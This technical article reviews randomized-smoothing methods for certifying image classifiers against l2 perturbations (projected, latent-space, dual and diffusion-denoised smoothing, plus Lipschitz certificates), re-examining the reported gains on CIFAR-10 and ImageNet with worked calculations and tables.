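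These factors do not apply to the certified radius. The volumes for ordinary smoothing correspond to median radii of 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on SVHN. A ball with the volume that projected smoothing achieved would need a radius of 1.24 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on SVHN. But when Pfrommer and colleagues plotted the radii for CIFAR-10, the curves with and without projection were very similar. An attacker with a fixed l2 budget is therefore about as constrained as before.

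### What determines the volume figure

The volume reported for projected smoothing is the lower bound from the volume theorem, which stops increasing once the certified radius exceeds a small limit. The limit depends on p, d and t, the image's unavoidable deviation from mid-grey. The median volume on CIFAR-10 implies a t of about 0.40 and a limit of 0.014. If every image had a certified radius of only 0.02, the reported median would be the same.

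On SVHN the same calculation gives a t of about 0.30 and a limit of 0.010. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the larger gain on SVHN to its images being easier to compress. The projected volume is 1,597 orders of magnitude larger on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. Keeping 150 directions instead of 450 accounts for about 635 of these, and the lower t accounts for the rest. Both discarding more directions and having less contrast in the dataset lower t, and the published figures do not separate the two effects.

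Pfrommer and colleagues also varied p, the number of directions kept. On CIFAR-10, classifiers that kept 300 or more directions had similar accuracy for small certified regions, and the certified volume grew as p fell. The researchers recommend keeping enough directions to explain 95% to 99% of the variance, and found that the exact choice mattered little.

Random directions did worse than PCA in this test because PCA preserves the picture with fewer directions. Random directions reconstruct images poorly, so the researchers kept 1,500 of them to get comparable accuracy. At the same t, going from 450 to 1,500 directions lowers the volume bound by about 1,800 orders of magnitude.

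The arguments for using volume are that a cylinder has no single radius and that earlier papers on unevenly shaped regions also used it. Unlike a radius, volume also reflects the fact that the classifier ignores the discarded directions. But an attacker does not pick images at random from the cube. For a projected classifier, it would be more informative to report certified accuracy against the length of the change in the kept directions, and to measure separately how much accuracy an unprojected classifier loses when the input changes in the discarded directions.

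### Larger radii from low-rank noise

Awasthi and colleagues measured the l2 radius itself. They built on the method of Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), which trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples. They trained ResNet-32 networks with and without PCA projection on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks with projection used 1.13 times as much noise. Projection barely increased training time, from 21.27 to 21.29 seconds per epoch in one setting.

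When both networks were trained on CIFAR-10 against changes of length 1.0, the projected network certified more images at large radii and lost little or no accuracy on unattacked images. In a comparison across all training settings, the method of Salman and colleagues certified at least 35% of images at a radius of 1.0 only when its accuracy on unattacked images dropped to about 50%. With projection, that accuracy was about 65%.

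Part of this 15-point gap may come from the sampling ceiling. The table shows the largest radius each noise level in the experiment can certify with the usual 100,000 samples.

| Attack length in training | Ordinary σ | Largest radius | Projected σ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 2.16 |

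Among the ordinary networks, only the one trained with the most noise can certify anything at a radius of 1.0. With projection, the middle setting (σ = 0.28) can also barely reach that radius, and a network trained with σ = 0.28 will usually classify unattacked images better than one trained with σ = 0.50. But an ordinary network with σ = 0.28 would have the same maximum certified radius of 1.08. Without a comparison to that network, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the projection and how much from the slightly larger noise.

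At very small radii the ordinary networks did better, because projection discards some information. The gains therefore come at larger radii, where certified accuracy is already low. At 35%, nearly two thirds of the images have no guarantee. An attacker who knows this can choose a smaller change, for which projection makes the guarantee slightly worse. Awasthi and colleagues answer that a defender rarely knows the size of the attack in advance, so a large gain at larger radii is worth a small loss at small ones.

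Learning the projection together with the network gave similar results to PCA, which suggests that PCA is a reasonable linear projection for these images. A nonlinear projection might still keep more of the useful information.

Awasthi and colleagues report much higher certified accuracy with projection for l-infinity attacks on discrete cosine transform coefficients, on both datasets and across the training settings. At equal p_A, dividing by the projection's infinity-to-2 norm instead of √d raises the l-infinity radius by a factor of about 1.8, and the extra noise raises it by a further factor of 1.13, for a total of about 2.1. Most of the improvement comes from the conversion between norms. The experiment has no comparison for l-infinity changes to pixels.

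### Adding noise inside an encoder

Projection can also make certification faster. In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) put an encoder in front of the classifier and added the noise to the encoder's output. The encoder then runs once per image, and only the remaining layers run on every noisy copy. If the encoder does 80% of the computation, certifying an image takes about a fifth of the usual time.

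Projected smoothing brings no such reduction in computing time, although Kumari and colleagues suggest that working in fewer dimensions could make it faster. The method still runs the full network on every noisy copy, and computing the volume bound adds about as much time as the sampling takes.

Noise added after an encoder E gives a certified radius around the encoded image E(x), and someone has to convert this into a distance between images. Suppose that E can lengthen a change by at most a factor L, known as its Lipschitz constant:

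‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

A radius R around E(x) then guarantees the label for image changes of length up to R/L. With R = 2 and L = 40, that length is 0.05.

Without L, the radius R in the embedding space does not imply any radius in the input space. Doubling the encoder's outputs, the noise level and the scale that the later layers expect would double both R and L without changing the classifier. A pretrained image encoder may have a very large L, because training usually doesn't limit it. If small perturbations can fool an encoder, it must greatly amplify some input changes, and the certificate depends on these changes.

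Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by using orthogonal layers, for which L is 1. Pfrommer and colleagues explain that the radius then carries over to the image unchanged. They consider this guarantee very conservative because it is based on the largest possible stretch in every direction, including directions that the encoder shrinks or discards.

For any encoder E, the certified region is exactly the set of images whose encodings lie within R of E(x). For a linear projection, this region is the cylinder. We can check whether an image is in the region by encoding it, but for a nonlinear encoder this doesn't tell us how far x is from the nearest image outside it. An attacker might leave the region with a change too small to see.

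A designer can also add the noise to the image and then encode every noisy copy. The certificate then applies directly to image changes and doesn't require L, but the encoder has to run 100,000 times. For a linear projection with orthonormal directions, the radius is the same whether the noise is added before or after encoding. For a general encoder, adding the noise after encoding is faster, but the certificate then applies to changes in the encoding rather than in the image.

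### Splitting an image into two smaller ones

Dual randomized smoothing, the method of Xia and colleagues, reduces the dimension without discarding any pixels. It divides the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, then makes one smaller image from the pixels on one diagonal of each block and a second from the pixels on the other diagonal. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so each smaller image still shows most of the picture. Each has half as many coordinates as the original, which is 1,536 for CIFAR-10 and 75,264 for ImageNet.

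The method adds Gaussian noise to each half separately, then enlarges each noisy half to the original size by interpolation so that a pretrained network can process it. One network classifies the set of pixels called the left half, and another classifies the right half. The smoothed classifier adds the two probabilities for each label and returns the label with the largest total.

The certificate follows from the ordinary formula. Let R_left and R_right be the radii that ordinary smoothing would give for the two halves.

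1. A change of length a to the left half lowers Φ⁻¹ of the left probability of label A by at most a/σ. A change of length b to the right half does the same there, by at most b/σ.
2. The label cannot change while the two probabilities of A add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, such as 0.6 and 0.4, their values of Φ⁻¹ cancel.
3. At the start these values add up to (R_left + R_right)/σ. To bring the sum down to zero, the attacker needs a + b to be at least R_left + R_right.
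4. The halves share no pixels, so the total length of the change is √(a² + b²). For a fixed a + b this is smallest when a and b are equal, which gives

R = (R_left + R_right)/√2.

With σ = 0.25 and a probability of 0.99 on each half, both radii are 0.58 and R is 0.82. The certified radius therefore grows by a factor of √2 if each half is as easy to classify under noise as the whole image.

The formula gives a larger radius partly because it uses a fact about the classifier that the ordinary certificate leaves out. A base classifier could toss a coin for each noisy copy to choose which half to use. Ordinary smoothing of this classifier produces the same labels as dual smoothing, and p_A = 0.99 gives a radius of 0.58. The higher radius of 0.82 depends on the fact that a change to one half can't affect the vote on the other.

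Xia and colleagues present dual smoothing as a solution to a certified radius that falls as 1/√d. They write that its upper bound falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the dimensions of the two halves. For equal halves this is 2√2/√d, so the bound still falls as 1/√d. With Gaussian noise of fixed σ, the bound tends to 5σ for ordinary smoothing and 7.1σ for dual smoothing as d grows, an improvement by a factor of √2 at any resolution.

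Xia and colleagues found no general formula for three or more pieces, because an attacker may need a smaller change if some pieces are left alone. For example, if each of three pieces has a radius of 3.81σ, the largest that 100,000 samples allow, attacking all three equally takes a change of length 6.6σ, but attacking only two takes 6.3σ.

### Why an ideal linear classifier gains nothing

Suppose a linear classifier has weights (½, ½, ½, ½) and an image lies at a distance of 1 from its boundary. The image's four pixels form two pairs, each contributing 0.5 to the score. The weights for each pair have a length of 0.71, so the pair's distance from its own boundary is 0.5/0.71 = 0.71, and this is also its certified radius. The combined radius is (0.71 + 0.71)/√2 = 1, the same as ordinary smoothing gives for the whole image.

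Dual smoothing of two linear classifiers gives another linear classifier of the whole image, with a certified radius equal to the distance to its decision boundary. Ordinary smoothing certifies the same distance, so splitting the image cannot improve on the best linear classifier.

In this example, each half has a smaller radius than the whole image because it contains only half the evidence. A half can be as reliable as the whole at the same σ only if the network for whole images fails to combine the evidence from both halves. For instance, if the two halves were identical, averaging each pair of copied pixels would raise the radius from 0.58 to 0.82 without splitting the image. Any gain from dual smoothing therefore depends on how well the network for whole images uses similar pixels.

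### Measured gains from splitting

Xia and colleagues tested ResNet-110 networks on every fifth CIFAR-10 test image and ResNet-50 networks on every hundredth ImageNet validation image (500 images). A comparison at the same noise level between networks trained on images with Gaussian noise shows how much of the possible factor of 1.41 they achieved.

| Dataset and noise level | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, split | Average radius, ordinary | Average radius, split | Gain in radius |
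|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 76.2% | 78.1% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 1.30 times |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 66.4% | 64.4% | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.11 times |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 67.0% | 67.6% | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.29 times |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 57.2% | 54.0% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.15 times |

Predictions from half the image were nearly as reliable as those from the whole image at the lower noise level, but not at the higher one, presumably because the network then needs all the pixels to classify the image despite the noise. The gain was about the same on both datasets, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many coordinates. This is what we would expect if the gain came from a constant factor, and it is evidence against the idea that splitting relieves a problem that worsens with dimension.

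A designer can also use the improved formula to reduce the noise. On ImageNet, dual smoothing with σ = 0.36 had the same average radius (0.73) as ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.50, and its accuracy was higher (61.6% versus 57.2%).

The next table gives certified accuracy at three radii, with ordinary smoothing first and dual smoothing second. Each accuracy is the best over the noise levels tested, two for ordinary smoothing and four for dual smoothing. Consistency training rewards a network for making the same prediction on different noisy copies of an image.

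| Dataset and training | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 42.4%, 50.2% | 22.2%, 24.7% | 9.9%, 12.9% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 57.2%, 59.2% | 36.3%, 38.6% | 25.0%, 26.7% |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 48.4%, 52.0% | 38.0%, 38.4% | 28.4%, 29.8% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 54.0%, 58.4% | 42.2%, 44.1% | 35.0%, 36.6% |

Dual smoothing is ahead in every cell, usually by 2 to 4 points. Several of the ImageNet differences are smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points from using 500 images, but both methods were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Better training made a larger difference than splitting on CIFAR-10, where consistency training alone raised certified accuracy at r = 0.5 by 14.8 points and splitting alone raised it by 7.8 points.

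Dual smoothing also runs two networks, and averaging networks helps by itself. When Xia and colleagues doubled the number of networks in one CIFAR-10 setting, certified accuracy at r = 0.5 rose from 50.2% to 54.6%. Ordinary smoothing used only one network and half as many noisy samples in total in these comparisons, so its disadvantage comes partly from using less computation.

At r = 2.0, ordinary smoothing certifies no images in any setting tested, while dual smoothing certifies up to 17.4% on CIFAR-10 and 29.0% on ImageNet with consistency training. The contrast comes from the experiment's noise levels. Ordinary smoothing was limited to σ = 0.50, where 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.91. Splitting the input multiplies that limit by √2, to 2.70. At σ = 0.36, the limit for dual smoothing is only 1.94, so it also certifies no images at r = 2.0. With σ = 1.00, Cohen and colleagues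 had already certified 19% of ImageNet images at this radius by ordinary smoothing. Dual smoothing with the same kind of training certified 21.0%.

### Denoising the two halves together

Xia and colleagues report their largest gains from combining dual smoothing with a diffusion model, a generative network that can remove noise from an image before classification. Certified accuracy at r = 0.5 rose from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 46.2% to 53.4% on ImageNet.

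The theorem does not cover these figures. Xia and colleagues found that the diffusion model worked better on the whole image, so they rejoined the two noisy halves before denoising. Each classifier then receives pixels that depend on both halves, so a change to the right half can also affect the vote on the left, and step 1 of the proof fails. They justify this by saying that a perturbation aimed at the classifier has little effect on the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. That may be true of existing attacks, but a certificate has to hold for every possible change.

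A weaker guarantee still holds. A change of total length c can now lower Φ⁻¹ of both probabilities by up to c/σ, so the label is guaranteed to stay the same as long as c is below (R_left + R_right)/2. This radius is smaller than the claimed one by a factor of √2, so an image that counted as certified at 0.5 is certified only at 0.35. The table applies this correction and compares the results with values for ordinary smoothing at the smaller radius, interpolated between the radii that Xia and colleagues report.

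| Dataset | Claimed radius | Corrected radius | Split | Ordinary, at the corrected radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 67.9% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 42.4% | 47% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.35 | 53.4% | 52% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 0.71 | 41.0% | 39% |

The gains of 7 to 11 points shrink to 1 or 2 points or turn into a loss. This suggests that the original gains were so large because joint denoising gave each half information from the whole image, while the formula treated the halves as independent. Denoising each half separately would restore the guarantee but probably lower accuracy.

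### Recent certificates for full-size images

Diffusion denoising can provide a valid certificate without splitting or projecting the input. In its usual form, the method adds noise to every pixel of the full image, a diffusion model removes it, and an ordinary network classifies the result. The diffusion model and the network together form the base classifier, so the formula for R applies directly to the original pixels.

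A denoiser, like a linear projection, removes noise from the input. The projection removes the noise outside a fixed subspace, whereas a denoiser trained on photographs can remove noise along directions that depend on the picture, including where the set of photographs is curved. The denoiser need not ignore any fixed direction completely, so the certified region is in general only the usual ball.

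In the ordinary-smoothing results of Xia and colleagues, denoising raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5 from 42.4% to 57.8%, twice the gain from splitting. On ImageNet, denoising gave 46.2%, compared with 48.4% for training on noisy images. This may be because denoised images differ from real photographs in ways the classifier has not learned to handle. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate these differences and reports significantly better l2 robustness as a result. Its ImageNet system combines a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT-v2, an image classifier of 87 million.

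*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) instead changes the denoising process. It uses a diffusion model for images of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 coordinates) and a larger version of BEiT with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Extra denoising steps add randomness, so the same noisy copy can receive different labels. Taking the majority of five votes for each copy reduced accuracy on unattacked images but increased certified accuracy. Voting pushes the probability of an already likely label closer to 1, and the certified radius depends on that probability.

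Both methods keep all the input coordinates and try to raise p_A with a better base classifier. They are compatible with projection, but projection may add little to a strong denoiser, which already removes much of the noise in directions where photographs hardly vary.

Another group of methods, Lipschitz certificates, uses no noise and instead limits how fast the network's scores can change with the input. If an input change of length c can move the whole vector of scores by at most Lc, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2·Lc. The label therefore cannot change within a radius equal to the gap between the top two scores divided by √2·L. This is the bound that Zeng and colleagues used for their encoder, applied to the entire network. It takes a single run of the network and has no ceiling of 3.8σ, because it involves no sampling.

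*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters. According to the paper, randomized smoothing needs too many network runs per image, and its error rate, though usually below 0.1%, is too high for security-critical uses. Both objections apply equally to the projected and split versions. A Lipschitz certificate avoids both problems but requires a network designed to keep L small.
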